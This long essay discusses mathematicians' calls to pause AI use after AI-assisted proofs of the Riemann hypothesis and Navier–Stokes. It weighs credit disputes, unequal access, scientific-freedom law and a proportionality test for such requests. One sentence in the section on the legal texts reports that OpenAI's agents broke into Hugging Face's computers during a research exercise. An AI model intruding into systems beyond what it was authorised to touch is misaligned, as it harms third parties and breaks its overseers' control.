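The members of the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence describe an old norm of their field that mathematicians should understand the argument of any paper they publish, have checked it themselves and take full responsibility for it. For most of history it was hard to check a proof without understanding it, since the only way to check one was to follow its reasoning. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* points out that with Lean, a mathematician can now be sure a theorem is true without having any idea why.

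Alpöge's Riemann proof is an extreme case. He released 17 million lines of Lean code and no readable paper. In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand, according to press coverage quoted in the Off the Kuff blog post *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

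Mathematicians can also have trouble recovering the reasoning afterwards. Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge showed in October that OpenAI's Lean proof for Navier–Stokes does not match the paper published with it, the Hindustan Times reported. Hansen thinks the Lean code probably solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. But mathematicians could not have learned the verified argument by studying the paper.

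A defender of such releases could reply that knowing a statement is true is valuable in itself. Many published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, so a proof of it also proves them. Understanding may also come later, if people have the time and money to work on it. The medallists accept that solutions could benefit humanity but think this depends on mathematicians being willing to take up the ideas. Otherwise, in words quoted by Mint, "the crucial human transmission chain between mathematicians would be lost".

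The number theorist's use of ChatGPT adds to this harm only if she publishes, or relies on, arguments she can't explain. The loss of understanding is therefore a reason to work differently rather than to stop using AI. For people who turn machine proofs into readable papers, it is even a reason to continue, because without them fewer people would understand the results.

### Credit: the Navier–Stokes dispute

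The dispute over who deserves credit for Navier–Stokes began with two teams working on similar problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge had collaborated for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other AI tools. Alpöge is an Anthropic employee but says the collaboration was personal. On 7 September they announced, among other results, a "blowup" for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They had proved that the fluid's speed can become infinite in finite time when a smooth outside force acts on it. The next day, OpenAI announced a blowup for the harder Navier–Stokes equations, also with an outside force.

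OpenAI says its agents found the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. Because of the rumours, it believed the pair had also solved Navier–Stokes, so it then contacted them and offered to publish at the same time and recognise their priority. It learned that they had the Euler result, and it acknowledges that they were first to it. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was public, and that the proofs differ significantly. Its own Euler result concerned a different version, without the outside force.

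Buckmaster describes the contacts differently. He says he wrote to a mathematician at OpenAI on 3 September, before the agents had finished, to say that he and Alpöge would soon post results. He alleges that in the conversations that followed, the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Buckmaster had also kept drafts in Codex, and he asked whether OpenAI's model had access to them or had been trained on them. He said he did not know the answer and was not accusing anyone.

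Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that he also apologised for one remark. Alpöge later praised OpenAI's "good taste" in his November note on the Riemann hypothesis, and said the company's earlier work had shown him that Navier–Stokes would be solved.

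OpenAI first said it could not rule out that the drafts had an influence through de-identified data, then announced that an internal investigation had ruled this out. The statement quoted by Smithsonian Magazine covers Buckmaster's Codex prompts "over the last two months", but the collaboration was about a year old. The company may well be right, but it was investigating itself, and outsiders cannot settle the question from these statements. They also cannot tell who is right about the private conversations.

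There is more agreement about Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who work in Spain and were on neither team. Quanta Magazine reported that they had developed the strategy behind the results and that both teams relied heavily on it. Fefferman called them the heroes of the story, and Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal. Córdoba told Scientific American that they were "a little bit in shock".

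A researcher who fears for her unpublished ideas can protect them by keeping them out of a company's products. Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, has spent almost 12 years on his own proof of the Riemann hypothesis. According to Conrad, his thesis adviser, Masullo avoided AI partly because he feared that a model might produce a proof without giving due credit.

His precaution would not have helped Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who had already published their approach. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that models often fail to cite the published human work they draw on. The number theorist will do more to protect other people's credit by tracing and citing the sources of anything a model gives her than by cancelling her subscription.

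### Training, and which questions scientists study

AHM warns that students are losing opportunities to acquire the deep understanding expected of mathematicians, according to La Nación. Evidence on how AI affects whole fields comes mostly from outside mathematics. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They trained a language model to identify papers that used AI methods from their titles and abstracts, and it found 310,957, or 0.75 per cent. When they checked the model against experts' judgements on a sample, it scored 0.875 on a scale where 1 means no false alarms and no misses.

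Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times more papers and received 4.84 times more citations than those who didn't. Junior scientists who used it took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, compared with 8.70 years for those who didn't.

Hao and colleagues compared the range of topics by representing each paper as a point in a mathematical space where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew batches of AI papers and of other papers and measured how much of the space each batch covered. The median coverage was 4.63 per cent lower for the AI batches. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22 per cent less likely to engage with one another. The most likely explanation they found is that AI work is concentrated in areas with plenty of data.

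These figures don't establish that AI caused any of this. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner. Scientists who publish a lot also have more chances to produce at least one AI paper, the criterion the study uses to group people in its career analysis. Hao and colleagues found that the advantage held up among scientists with similar early careers, but they acknowledge that they cannot fully identify the causal link.

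The finding about narrowing needs similar caution because it comes from comparing AI papers with other papers, which doesn't tell us what the same scientists would have studied without AI. The method also misses AI use that isn't mentioned in a paper's title or abstract, and most of the period studied predates chatbots. The study excludes mathematics and computer science, so for the number theorist it is at most a warning about what could happen in her field. She could respond by choosing an unfashionable problem, with or without AI.

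A less prominent figure relates more directly to AHM's worry. Teams on AI papers averaged 1.99 junior scientists, compared with 2.89 on other papers. This too is only a correlation, but in mathematics it could arise when a professor gives ChatGPT a small problem that she would once have given to a doctoral student. Her own choice would then be causing the harm, and she could end it without giving up her other uses of AI.

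### Unequal access and the Simons fund

A mathematician without access to the best models now has to compete with people who have that access. *The AI dissenter viewpoint*, a post by the blogger tasmin, says that people who prompt models spend money where others spend labour and time. *Mathematicians need to act*, also by tasmin, discusses new results on Ramsey numbers, which measure how large a network must be before certain patterns become unavoidable. The results cost about $2,000 in model use. Some research grants would cover that, but it is a lot for a mathematician without one, and no mathematics department could afford the millions that OpenAI spent on Navier–Stokes.

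AGMAI's complaint about a two-tier system concerns the gap between the companies and everyone else, who can't buy access to the companies' internal models. The Indian Express' *‘Mathematicians did not ask for this’* reports the group's fear that this gap will alienate mathematicians from their own discipline.

The companies' main answer is a $15 million programme run by the Simons Foundation. OpenAI and Anthropic each committed $5 million, though Anthropic's figure includes computing and access to Claude as well as cash, and the foundation presumably provides the rest. NDTV reported that the foundation will manage the awards, partly through an open call for proposals. The money is for workshops, conferences and other projects in which mathematicians can evaluate AI-assisted results, learn to use the tools and agree on standards.

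This is a real concession, close to the funding AGMAI had asked for. David Spergel, the foundation's president, says the community, not any single company, should drive these discussions. But the programme is small next to the problem. If Truthout's estimate is right, OpenAI spent at least as much on one proof as the three partners have offered to the whole field. The companies still decide which models the supported researchers can use. Some of OpenAI's contribution is also meant to help mathematicians examine results that OpenAI itself published, which is work the company created.

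Critics can reasonably suspect that OpenAI also wanted better publicity. Antena 3's Romanian report *OpenAI donează 5 milioane de dolari matematicienilor, după acuzații de plagiat* presents the donation as following an outcry among mathematicians. But a workshop funded by the donation could be useful whatever the motive.

Stopping does almost nothing to reduce unequal access. If the number theorist gives up her subscription, she joins the people with less access and nobody else gains any. A mathematician with early access to an internal model could narrow the gap between individual mathematicians by giving it up, but the gap between the company and the field would remain. She might do more good by pressing the company to widen access, or by running colleagues' problems if her access terms allow it. Running those problems would conflict with AGMAI's request, so she would have to decide whether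 she cares more about fair access or about ending the tests.

### Complicity

In its summary of its aims, as reported by La Nación, AHM mentions the industry's serious social, environmental and economic effects and says its members strive not to be complicit in them. This is a different kind of argument because it can hold even if one researcher's pause would change nothing. A person who buys stolen goods does wrong even if the theft has already happened and the thief would have found another buyer. Similarly, a researcher who benefits from a system built on other people's uncredited work, or on heavy energy use, may share responsibility for it even if her share is too small to measure.

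The argument depends on whether the alleged wrongs occurred, and the evidence is uneven. On copyright, the Leiden text asserts that many models rely on data obtained by exploiting licences that were not written with AI in mind, or by "simply violating copyright protections". AHM's October statement refers to accusations of plagiarism and copyright infringement against OpenAI. These claims are serious, but they are not court findings, and they may be truer of some companies than of others.

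Some critics object to AI's effect on the environment. OpenAI disclosed that its agents produced about 300 billion tokens (fragments of text) across all the problems they attempted, but it gave no figure for energy in its announcement. That effort was exceptional, and asking a few questions about a lemma uses far less computation. Critics also object to the treatment of workers who label training data. A researcher who stops for that reason should find out what is known about the company whose AI she uses, since a general suspicion of the industry would apply equally to many other products she uses.

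She also has to decide how far the principle extends. Universities buy computers, flights and journal subscriptions from companies with faults, and most academics don't think every purchase makes them complicit. They could still treat AI companies differently if the wrong is more serious or more closely connected to the product. Copyright is probably the best case for such a distinction, because if the accusation is true, the disputed material helped make the product she is using.

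This argument is about her own participation in the harm, so whether her stopping would reduce the harm doesn't settle it. Cancelling one subscription ends her participation, even though it will hardly change OpenAI's energy use or its treatment of authors. The argument doesn't fit a pause well unless she can name a change that would end the wrong, such as a licensing agreement with publishers. Without one, she has a reason to abstain, or to move to a smaller or non-proprietary model with a better record.

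### The case for carrying on

Some of AI's benefits directly address the worries about it. AI-written proofs can contain errors that are hard to spot, but language models make it easier to write proofs in a form that a computer can check. Andrew Sutherland of MIT told MIT News that language models are rapidly making such tools accessible to working mathematicians. In November, two organisations that support Lean and its library certified the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after Alpöge posted them, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. A team of human referees could not have read the proof's 250,000 pages in that time.

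Several mathematicians with no obvious reason to flatter the companies are pleased with the results. Fefferman said he was thrilled that somebody had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Daniel Litt, who was sympathetic to the Leiden Declaration, told Gizmodo that AI could help with a lot of interesting mathematics, although he doubted it would do so on its own. Buckmaster, who had more cause for complaint than most, kept working with AI. On 20 November he and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper claiming a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, a stronger result than OpenAI's. Nobody could fully check it then because they had not yet released the numerical data that a key step depends on.

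These are individual opinions, and Monash Lens found little consensus among working mathematicians, one of whom wrote of a "profound spiritual crisis". Terence Tao is also alarmed, but in remarks quoted in Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, he calls on mathematicians to organise, become activists and overhaul their profession by the end of the year. They could do this while still using the tools.

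Broader evidence also links AI use with original work. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (Ding, Lawson and Shapira, 2026) compared more than a million papers published between 2004 and 2024, counting a paper as creative if it was both novel and well cited. Papers that used AI were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely to be in the most creative tenth. Papers that applied existing AI tools did best at combining old ideas in unusual ways, while those that adapted AI to a particular problem did better at introducing new concepts.

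This doesn't contradict Hao and colleagues, since each paper can be more original while the papers as a group cover less ground. But it has the same weakness, because better researchers may have been more likely to choose AI.

The case for carrying on is strongest for people like the number theorist, who use released models and can check the results. It is weaker for companies that test open problems on internal models, because they could wait until release and let outside mathematicians try the problems too. The Navier–Stokes problem had been open for about 90 years, so people outside the companies would probably have lost little by getting the answer a few months later.

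## What scientific freedom protects and what force a request has

The number theorist may accept some of the reasons for stopping and still dislike the request. She has always chosen her own problems and methods, and she might see an appeal from strangers as an attack on that freedom. Whether the request is an attack depends on what the law protects and against whom.

### The legal texts

The main international guarantee of scientific freedom is Article 15(3) of the *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* (1966), in which the states that are party to the treaty undertake to respect "the freedom indispensable for scientific research and creative activity". Only governments make this promise, so a private association such as AHM can't break it. The United States, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so a researcher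 there would have to rely on the First Amendment and her university's own rules.

*Codifying the human right to science* (Schabas, 2023) describes a Cold War dispute behind the wording. The drafters disagreed about whether the right mainly concerned the freedom of scientists or the purposes of science. The Soviet Union wanted research to pursue progressive aims but failed to get this into the text. Even so, *The origin and contested meaning of freedom* (Kinzelbach, 2024), which traces the phrase back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, treats its meaning as still in dispute. AHM asks mathematicians to return to a science that centres human understanding. It is free to argue for that aim, but the Covenant gives the same protection to a mathematician who prefers a different one.

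The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights' *General comment No. 25* (2020) is the most detailed official reading of the clause. The committee, which monitors how states apply the Covenant, thinks the freedom includes at least the freedom to:

- define the aims of research and choose its methods;
- form a judgement without undue influence;
- cooperate with other researchers, at home and abroad;
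- share data and analysis with policymakers and, where possible, the public;
- question the ethics of a project openly, and withdraw from it on grounds of conscience.

Asking ChatGPT to look for a proof is a choice of method, so it falls under the first item. The committee also counts ordinary people who do science, which would include Dmitry Rybin, the start-up founder who found a counterexample about network flows.

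A government may restrict this freedom only by law and for the general welfare, and it must use the least restrictive means that would achieve its aim. States carry a strict burden of justification when they restrict the content of research. The committee accepts limits on applications more readily and gives more room there to the precautionary principle, which holds that people should act to prevent unacceptable harm before the science is certain.

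A test of a frontier model can be hard to classify as either research or application. OpenAI's agents were part of a research exercise when they broke into Hugging Face's computers, but Hugging Face was no better off than if a finished product had attacked it. A government could therefore make a reasonable case for treating some tests like applications.

*Innovating in uncharted terrain* (Mazibrada, Plozza and Porsdam Mann) describes the general comment as non-binding, so the comment's influence depends on whether governments and judges find it convincing.

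European Union law is firmer. Under Article 13 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, scientific research "shall be free of constraint". This binds the EU's institutions, as well as member states when they apply EU law. The Charter's official explanations allow governments to limit the right on the same grounds as freedom of expression. Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, also makes research free. It attaches no specific limit, and German courts accept only restrictions that protect other constitutional values. Sweden's constitution protects freedom of research "according to rules laid down in law", which gives its parliament more say over the limits.

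UNESCO's *Recommendation on Science and Scientific Researchers* (2018), which member states adopted in November 2017, offers more support to a researcher who wants to stop. It covers researchers regardless of employer, including those at private companies. Under it, they have the right to withdraw from a project on grounds of conscience if the science undermines human welfare, dignity or rights, or is "dual use", meaning that people could use it for harm as well as benefit. They also have a responsibility to report such concerns, and their employers should protect them from retribution.

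The UN committee's version of this right is broader because it has no such list of cases. This could matter to a mathematician under contract with an AI company. If she fears that her work is improving a model's ability to hack, she can invoke either text. If she objects only to the loss of human understanding in mathematics, the committee's version covers her, but she would have to interpret UNESCO's idea of human welfare broadly to rely on it. Neither text would help her much in court, since UNESCO's is a recommendation to governments.

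### The research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts some research from its rules but does not give researchers a right to experiment, although people sometimes cite it as if it did. Article 2(6), as reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or goes into service. Under the rest of that paragraph, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, other EU law still applies and testing in real-world conditions is not exempt.

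The legislators explain in Recital 25 (artificialintelligenceact.eu) that the Act should respect freedom of science and should not undermine research. The European Commission tells developers in its summary, *Scope and objectives*, that the regulation does not apply to research and prototyping before release.

The Act's research exemptions do little for the number theorist. ChatGPT is a commercial product, so the Act applies to it even when she uses it only for research, though most of the duties fall on OpenAI. The exemptions matter more to a company with an internal model. A developer that tries out an unfinished model on hard problems is testing it, which Article 2(8) exempts. If the same developer runs the model for weeks to solve famous problems and publishes the answers under its own name, a regulator could argue that it has put the model into service for its own use. Article 2(6) might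 not exempt the company either, because the company builds its models to sell as well as to study.

Even where an exclusion applies, it exempts the laboratory from only one set of rules. AGMAI can still ask the company to stop, and replying that the Act permits the work wouldn't address the request, because AGMAI never claimed that the work was illegal.

### What a researcher owes to each kind of requester

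Requests differ widely in force, which is better judged by what the requester can do to someone who refuses than by the wording. An advocacy group may "demand" a pause it cannot enforce, while a ministry may "invite" researchers to pause when it has the power to penalize refusal.

An appeal by an advocacy group has the least force. In *News, rumors, gossip*, siliconreckoner reports a similar appeal by Tasmin Chu, a graduate student at Caltech, who called on her blog for a moratorium on asking language models to prove new theorems. The moratorium would affect the number theorist more than AHM's appeal, since it covers every company's models and concerns how she uses them. But neither Chu nor AHM can do anything to the number theorist if she declines. She owes them an honest reading, and an answer if they wrote to her personally. If she argues against them in public, she should also tell readers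 about any money or access she has received from an AI company, because UNESCO lists disclosing conflicts of interest among researchers' responsibilities.

Guidance from a professional body deserves more weight, because the body usually consults its members and is affected by the results. A mathematician who departs from the Leiden Declaration, which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, should be able to explain why, but she doesn't have to follow it. Mathematicians need no licence to practise, so no professional body can bar them from practising as a medical council can bar a doctor. If she belongs to a society that has adopted a rule for its members, she should follow it, try to change it or leave.

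A funder or an employer can attach a condition to a grant or a job. A researcher can turn down the offer, but once she accepts the condition she is obliged to comply. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights says contractual limits on publishing should be reasonable, proportionate and consistent with the public interest. UNESCO adds that employers should put such limits in writing, as clearly as possible, and explain how to appeal. If a dean mentions in a corridor that the department would prefer no more papers with ChatGPT, without putting this in writing or explaining how to appeal, the researcher can fairly ask for the written policy before changing anything.

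A researcher may legally refuse a regulator's voluntary request, but the request comes from the state, and the Covenant bars states from interfering with research, directly or indirectly. An official who hints at consequences for refusing may therefore be restricting research without the required legal basis. The researcher owes the regulator a prompt and accurate reply, and can sensibly ask whether an order is likely to follow. Governments sometimes combine a voluntary request with a funding condition. In 2014, for example, the US government paused funding for certain experiments on dangerous viruses and asked researchers to stop voluntarily.

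A binding order is the only kind of request that a researcher must obey whatever she thinks of the reasons, at least while she challenges it in court. No country has ordered mathematicians to stop using AI, but detailed proposals exist for orders that would restrict some AI research. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty led by the United States and China. It would ban new training runs that use more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps) and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

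The number theorist could go on using existing models under such a treaty, but a colleague in computer science who studies more efficient ways to train them might have to give up her subject. This would restrict the content of research, so governments would have to meet the strict burden of justification. Scher and colleagues would point to the risk of human extinction, and they argue that a limit on training alone would fail because better algorithms would keep making models more capable. A critic could accept both points and still ask whether a narrower ban would be enough. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their treaty does not exist yet.

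### Why science should be free

The law protects scientific freedom but provides little justification for it. Philosophers have offered several justifications, which don't all lead to the same conclusion about a pause.

*The Republic of Science* (1962), by the chemist turned philosopher Michael Polanyi, compares scientists to people assembling a jigsaw puzzle. They work fastest if they can all see one another's progress and each looks for the next piece they can place. A director who assigned the pieces would slow them down, because no single person can foresee which step will become possible next. On this view, a central order to stop one line of research does damage that nobody can estimate in advance. An individual who stops after seeing what others have done is only adjusting to them, as Polanyi thought scientists should.

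Polanyi's argument supports a company with an internal model less strongly, because the puzzle-solvers coordinate by watching one another and nobody outside OpenAI can watch its agents at work. Polanyi also wanted scientists to hold one another to professional standards when they referee papers and fill posts, so he would probably have regarded the mathematicians' criticism of OpenAI as part of a healthy system.

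Scientists who adjust only to one another's discoveries, as Polanyi describes, pay no attention to people outside science, and they can coordinate very efficiently on something dangerous. Economists see the same problem in markets where buyers and sellers ignore pollution, and the usual remedy is for someone outside the market to intervene.

Torsten Wilholt, in *Scientific Freedom* (2010), distinguishes two grounds for that freedom. The epistemic ground, which resembles Polanyi's, is that nobody knows in advance which approach will succeed, so science does better when researchers choose for themselves and try many approaches. This is a reason to resist a pause that would push everyone into the same way of working. But it supports freedom only as long as free researchers do try different approaches. They may instead all adopt the same few models and choose problems that suit them, which is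 one explanation for the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found. In that case, a group that stops using AI may be adding the variety that the argument relies on.

Wilholt's political argument for scientific freedom is that citizens in a democracy rely on scientific knowledge to form opinions and vote, so powerful interests should not control how researchers produce it. This argument is most persuasive for research that bears on public decisions. A computer scientist who measures how well a frontier model can hack would have a strong reason to refuse a pause that left only the companies' own measurements. The number theorist can't make the same argument for a lemma about primes, because it won't affect an election, and the same is true of much of pure science. The argument applies to control by companies as well as governments, because a company that controls the models, the tests and the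 publicity is also a powerful interest.

Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that researchers sometimes have a duty not to investigate. His example is research into whether a disadvantaged group has less natural ability than others. In a prejudiced society, people will overrate evidence for that belief, which will harm the group, and evidence against it will help the group little. Kitcher concluded that scientists who can foresee this should not study the question. But he opposed a legal ban, partly because it would convince many people that the authorities were hiding the truth.

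This allows that a researcher can have a duty to pause even when nobody may force her to, and a good request appeals to something close to that duty. But the duty depends on a prediction about how other people will use the results, and such predictions are easily biased. Requesters could describe almost any research they dislike as harmful, and the researcher may be just as biased when she predicts that her work will do no harm. The number theorist's own research has nothing like the imbalance in Kitcher's example. The prediction is harder for someone who helps make an internal model more capable.

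In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (2003), Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same duty as everyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, meaning they should not knowingly take unreasonable risks with other people or overlook risks they ought to have noticed. Being a scientist would excuse them only if knowledge mattered more than anything its pursuit might damage, and Douglas doesn't think it does. They can share this responsibility with an ethics committee, for example, but then they have to give the committee some say over their work.

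On Douglas's account, researchers have to think about the dangers of their work themselves. They can't cite scientific freedom to dismiss a request that points out a real danger, or let a respected group's request replace their own thinking about it. Her critics worry that scientists have no special training in weighing social consequences and no public mandate to do it. Douglas limits the duty to what a researcher could reasonably foresee, which helps a good deal in the number theorist's case. It helps less with frontier models, since even their developers disagree about what the models will be able to do next year.

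Of the four, Douglas is the most useful to someone who has received a request. Polanyi and Wilholt are mainly concerned with who should direct science, which AHM has no power to do. Kitcher's argument covers a narrow set of cases. The duty Douglas describes applies to all researchers, whether or not anyone has asked them to stop.

### Whether a voluntary request can infringe freedom

As a matter of law, it is nearly right to say that a voluntary request can't infringe anyone's freedom, since the researcher can decline. The duty to respect research falls on states, and AHM's members have freedoms of their own. UNESCO calls it "wholly legitimate, and indeed desirable" for researchers to form associations and defend their collective interests. A request also gives the researcher reasons, and her independence exists so that she can weigh them.

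The difficulty is deciding what influence is "undue". The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights includes protection from undue influence in the freedom of research, and asks states to stop private parties from interfering with people's right to take part in science. It lists universities, laboratories and scientific associations among those who might interfere, so the committee, at least, thinks a body like AHM could interfere.

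Others argue that social pressure can turn a request into a restriction. John Stuart Mill made the general point in *On Liberty* (1859), where he warned that society can oppress people through opinion and custom as effectively as through law. The claim is right about some kinds of pressure, but it can easily become an excuse for treating all criticism as persecution. Some cases that could plausibly follow from the 2026 appeals help to separate them:

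- A colleague criticises the number theorist on a blog for using ChatGPT. This is unpleasant, but it is argument, and he is using the same freedom that she is.
- A co-author who has joined AHM no longer wants to write with her. She loses something real, but nobody has a right to a particular collaborator.
- A journal requires authors to disclose their use of AI. This concerns the quality of papers and applies to everyone, so it restricts very little.
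- A hiring committee rejects applicants who have consulted for OpenAI, however good their mathematics is. This punishes people for declining a request that was supposed to be voluntary. If the university is public, the state itself may be interfering.
- A supervisor asks a doctoral student to take AHM's optional pledge. The student depends on the supervisor for a reference, so even a polite request may not feel like one.

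In the last two cases, unlike the others, someone with power over a researcher's career uses it against her for reasons unrelated to the quality of her work. Ostracism by colleagues is harder to classify because there is no sharp point at which it becomes an infringement. A colleague who stops talking to her is within his rights, but if a whole field did it, she could lose invitations, referees and eventually her post without anyone having decided to take them away.

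AHM's October statement contains no threats, so it passes this test as written. People who act on it could still fail the test. A department that supports the appeal can guard against this by keeping the question out of hiring and promotion decisions.

People who sign a petition or stop their work can also come under pressure. *Academic freedom in Europe* describes Turkish scholars who turned to the European Court of Human Rights after their universities dismissed them for signing the "Academics for Peace" petition. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, write that AI researchers who resist military uses of their work face career penalties and lose resources. Theirs is an advocacy paper that cites other work for this claim and gives no figures of its own, but the claim is plausible for researchers whose laboratories depend on defence contracts.

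### Pausing as a use of the freedom

Scientific freedom includes the right to withdraw from work and to refuse a method, so a researcher who pauses is exercising that freedom. A university that required every mathematician to use AI, or penalized those who wrote fewer papers because they didn't use it, would restrict AHM's members as much as a ban on AI would restrict everyone else.

Competition may do the same without any rule. tasmin argues that mathematicians now have a reason to keep ideas and proof sketches to themselves, because someone with a language model could finish the work first. They can either publish quickly or work alone for years, and long projects become riskier. If this is right, a mathematician who abstains has the same legal freedom as before but finds it harder to use. The argument is based on incentives, and evidence that mathematicians are acting on them would strengthen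 it.

Another limitation of withdrawal is that the project continues. Sahoo and colleagues therefore want institutions to have a veto over how others use research. A committee could stop a transfer to a military user, for instance, if the case met preset criteria, and the researcher could appeal. The veto would cover transfer and deployment but not inquiry or publication, which fits the UN committee's greater tolerance for limits on applications. They support the proposal with a simple mathematical model in which responsibility fades as more people share it. The model's numbers are assumptions, so it illustrates their argument but does not test it. They also admit that hostile actors could capture such a committee, and its power to block the release of work would make it a tempting target.

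### Private control of the tools

A researcher can lose access to a tool without anyone asking her to stop. AI companies decide who may use a model, at what price and under what terms, and a model can become unavailable altogether, as Claude Fable 5 did during its suspension in June 2026. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* warns that mathematics could lose autonomy as technology companies become more involved, with the field favouring questions because they suit the companies' methods.

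The Covenant gives this worry some support. Everyone has a right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, and the UN committee wants states to prevent private investment in scientific institutions from unduly influencing research or restricting researchers' freedom. A professor who can get access to an internal model only by promising not to criticise it would have a good complaint under that principle.

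Scientific freedom does not imply a right to use every model that exists. The committee accepts private research as compatible with the Covenant and often useful, and no text obliges a company to hand over an unfinished product. OpenAI's own mathematicians also have scientific freedom, including the freedom to choose hard problems, though their employer can direct most of what they do. When AGMAI asks OpenAI to stop testing, it is asking these mathematicians to give up some of this freedom. The request may well be justified, but its supporters rarely mention what the mathematicians would lose.

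### A proportionality test for AHM's request

Courts often use a four-step proportionality test to decide whether a government may restrict a right. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim, be suitable for achieving it, be necessary, meaning that no milder measure would work as well, and do more good than harm. AHM is not a government, so its requests don't have to pass this test. But the same steps are a good way for the number theorist to decide whether a request deserves her agreement and to see which part of it needs improving.

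The aim is legitimate. The Association for Human Mathematics (AHM) appeals to norms that keep mathematics trustworthy, ethically researched and in the public interest, and it objects to the release of over 700 files at once as "a demonstration of power". A mathematician can share these concerns even if she thinks AHM is too quick to reject OpenAI's claim to have advanced the subject. AHM's statement mentions lawsuits but doesn't present the boycott as a way to punish OpenAI over them, which would be a weaker aim.

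Whether the boycott suits its aim depends on who complies. If mathematicians who write test problems or appear in OpenAI's publicity withdrew, the company would lose something it wants, and it might publish more carefully to get them back. Cancelled subscriptions would do much less, because the number theorist's lemma is unrelated to how OpenAI releases its own results. If the people who write up machine proofs stopped, that would work against AHM's aim. The lack of a condition for ending the boycott is a weakness here too, because OpenAI can't tell what it would have to change.

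AHM and its critics have the most to argue about at the necessity step. A mathematician could refuse only work that involves internal models, or cooperate only if OpenAI follows AGMAI's recommendations on release. Both are milder than ending all work with the company. AHM could reply that AGMAI had already tried polite advice and that OpenAI had ignored much of it. That is a fair point, although a week is a short trial. A consultant could reasonably conclude that stronger pressure was necessary. For a subscriber, using the tool carefully and citing sources properly is milder than leaving and serves the aim at least as well.

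The balance also differs from person to person. The number theorist would lose little if she could switch to another company's model, but she would also achieve little. A consultant would give up income for a somewhat better chance of influencing OpenAI. Someone in the position of Jacob Tsimerman, who joined the company to work on AI safety, might have to give up safety work that benefits people outside mathematics. The boycott has no end date, which makes the burden heavier for all of them. When states take exceptional steps that set back people's access to science, the UN committee wants those steps to last only as long as necessary, which is a sensible standard for a boycott too.

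AHM's request passes the first step for everyone, but it passes the other three, at best, only for a fairly small group of consultants, testers and public supporters. AHM could do better with a narrower request, asking mathematicians to stop supplying problems, tests and publicity for OpenAI's internal models until the company explains how it chose its problems and how many similar ones its model failed to solve. Subscribers, safety researchers and people who explain existing proofs could carry on. OpenAI would know what to do, and the stop would be a pause as well as a boycott because it would end when the company met a stated condition.

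## Whether one researcher's pause makes a difference

The number theorist may think AHM has a point about OpenAI and still see no reason to cancel her subscription, because the company will go on testing hard problems without her money. An academic with early access to an internal model can similarly argue that if he gives up his access, OpenAI will probably give it to somebody else.

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" raised a version of this objection about whole laboratories. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described the laboratories' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. A mathematician who turns down a consulting contract loses the fee, but unlike a laboratory, he doesn't have to fear a rival.

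The objection that "others will do it anyway" is a claim about replaceability, the extent to which others would do the same work if this researcher stopped. It is often partly true, but it is completely true only if the replacement is just as good and starts at once. Even then, someone else might change course because the first researcher left, a possibility the objection doesn't cover.

### A calculation with invented numbers

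A simple formula keeps these points apart:

**Expected effect = (1 − replaceability) × direct effect + probability of tipping a collective decision × effect of that decision**

Replaceability runs from 0, if nobody takes the researcher's place, to 1, if somebody does all the same work immediately. A replacement who is less skilled or starts three months late gives a value in between. The direct effect is the harm pausing would prevent if nobody stepped in. The second half of the formula is the chance that this researcher's pause makes a company or a professional body change its policy, multiplied by the good the change would do.

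Replaceability should be judged by the number theorist's contribution to OpenAI, because that is the harm in question. She contributes a fee and perhaps some training data, and another customer can supply both. This holds even if she is hard to replace as a mathematician and nobody else would prove her lemma for years if she stopped using ChatGPT.

In the table, 1,000,000 units stand for all the good that would follow if OpenAI agreed to stop testing open problems on its internal models. Every number is invented to show how the inputs combine, and readers can substitute their own.

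| | User of a public model | Academic with early access to an internal model |
|---|---|---|
| Replaceability | 0.99 | 0.8 |
| Direct effect if nobody steps in | 1 | 500 |
| Direct effect after replacement | 0.01 | 100 |
| Probability of tipping OpenAI's decision | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Effect of that decision | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
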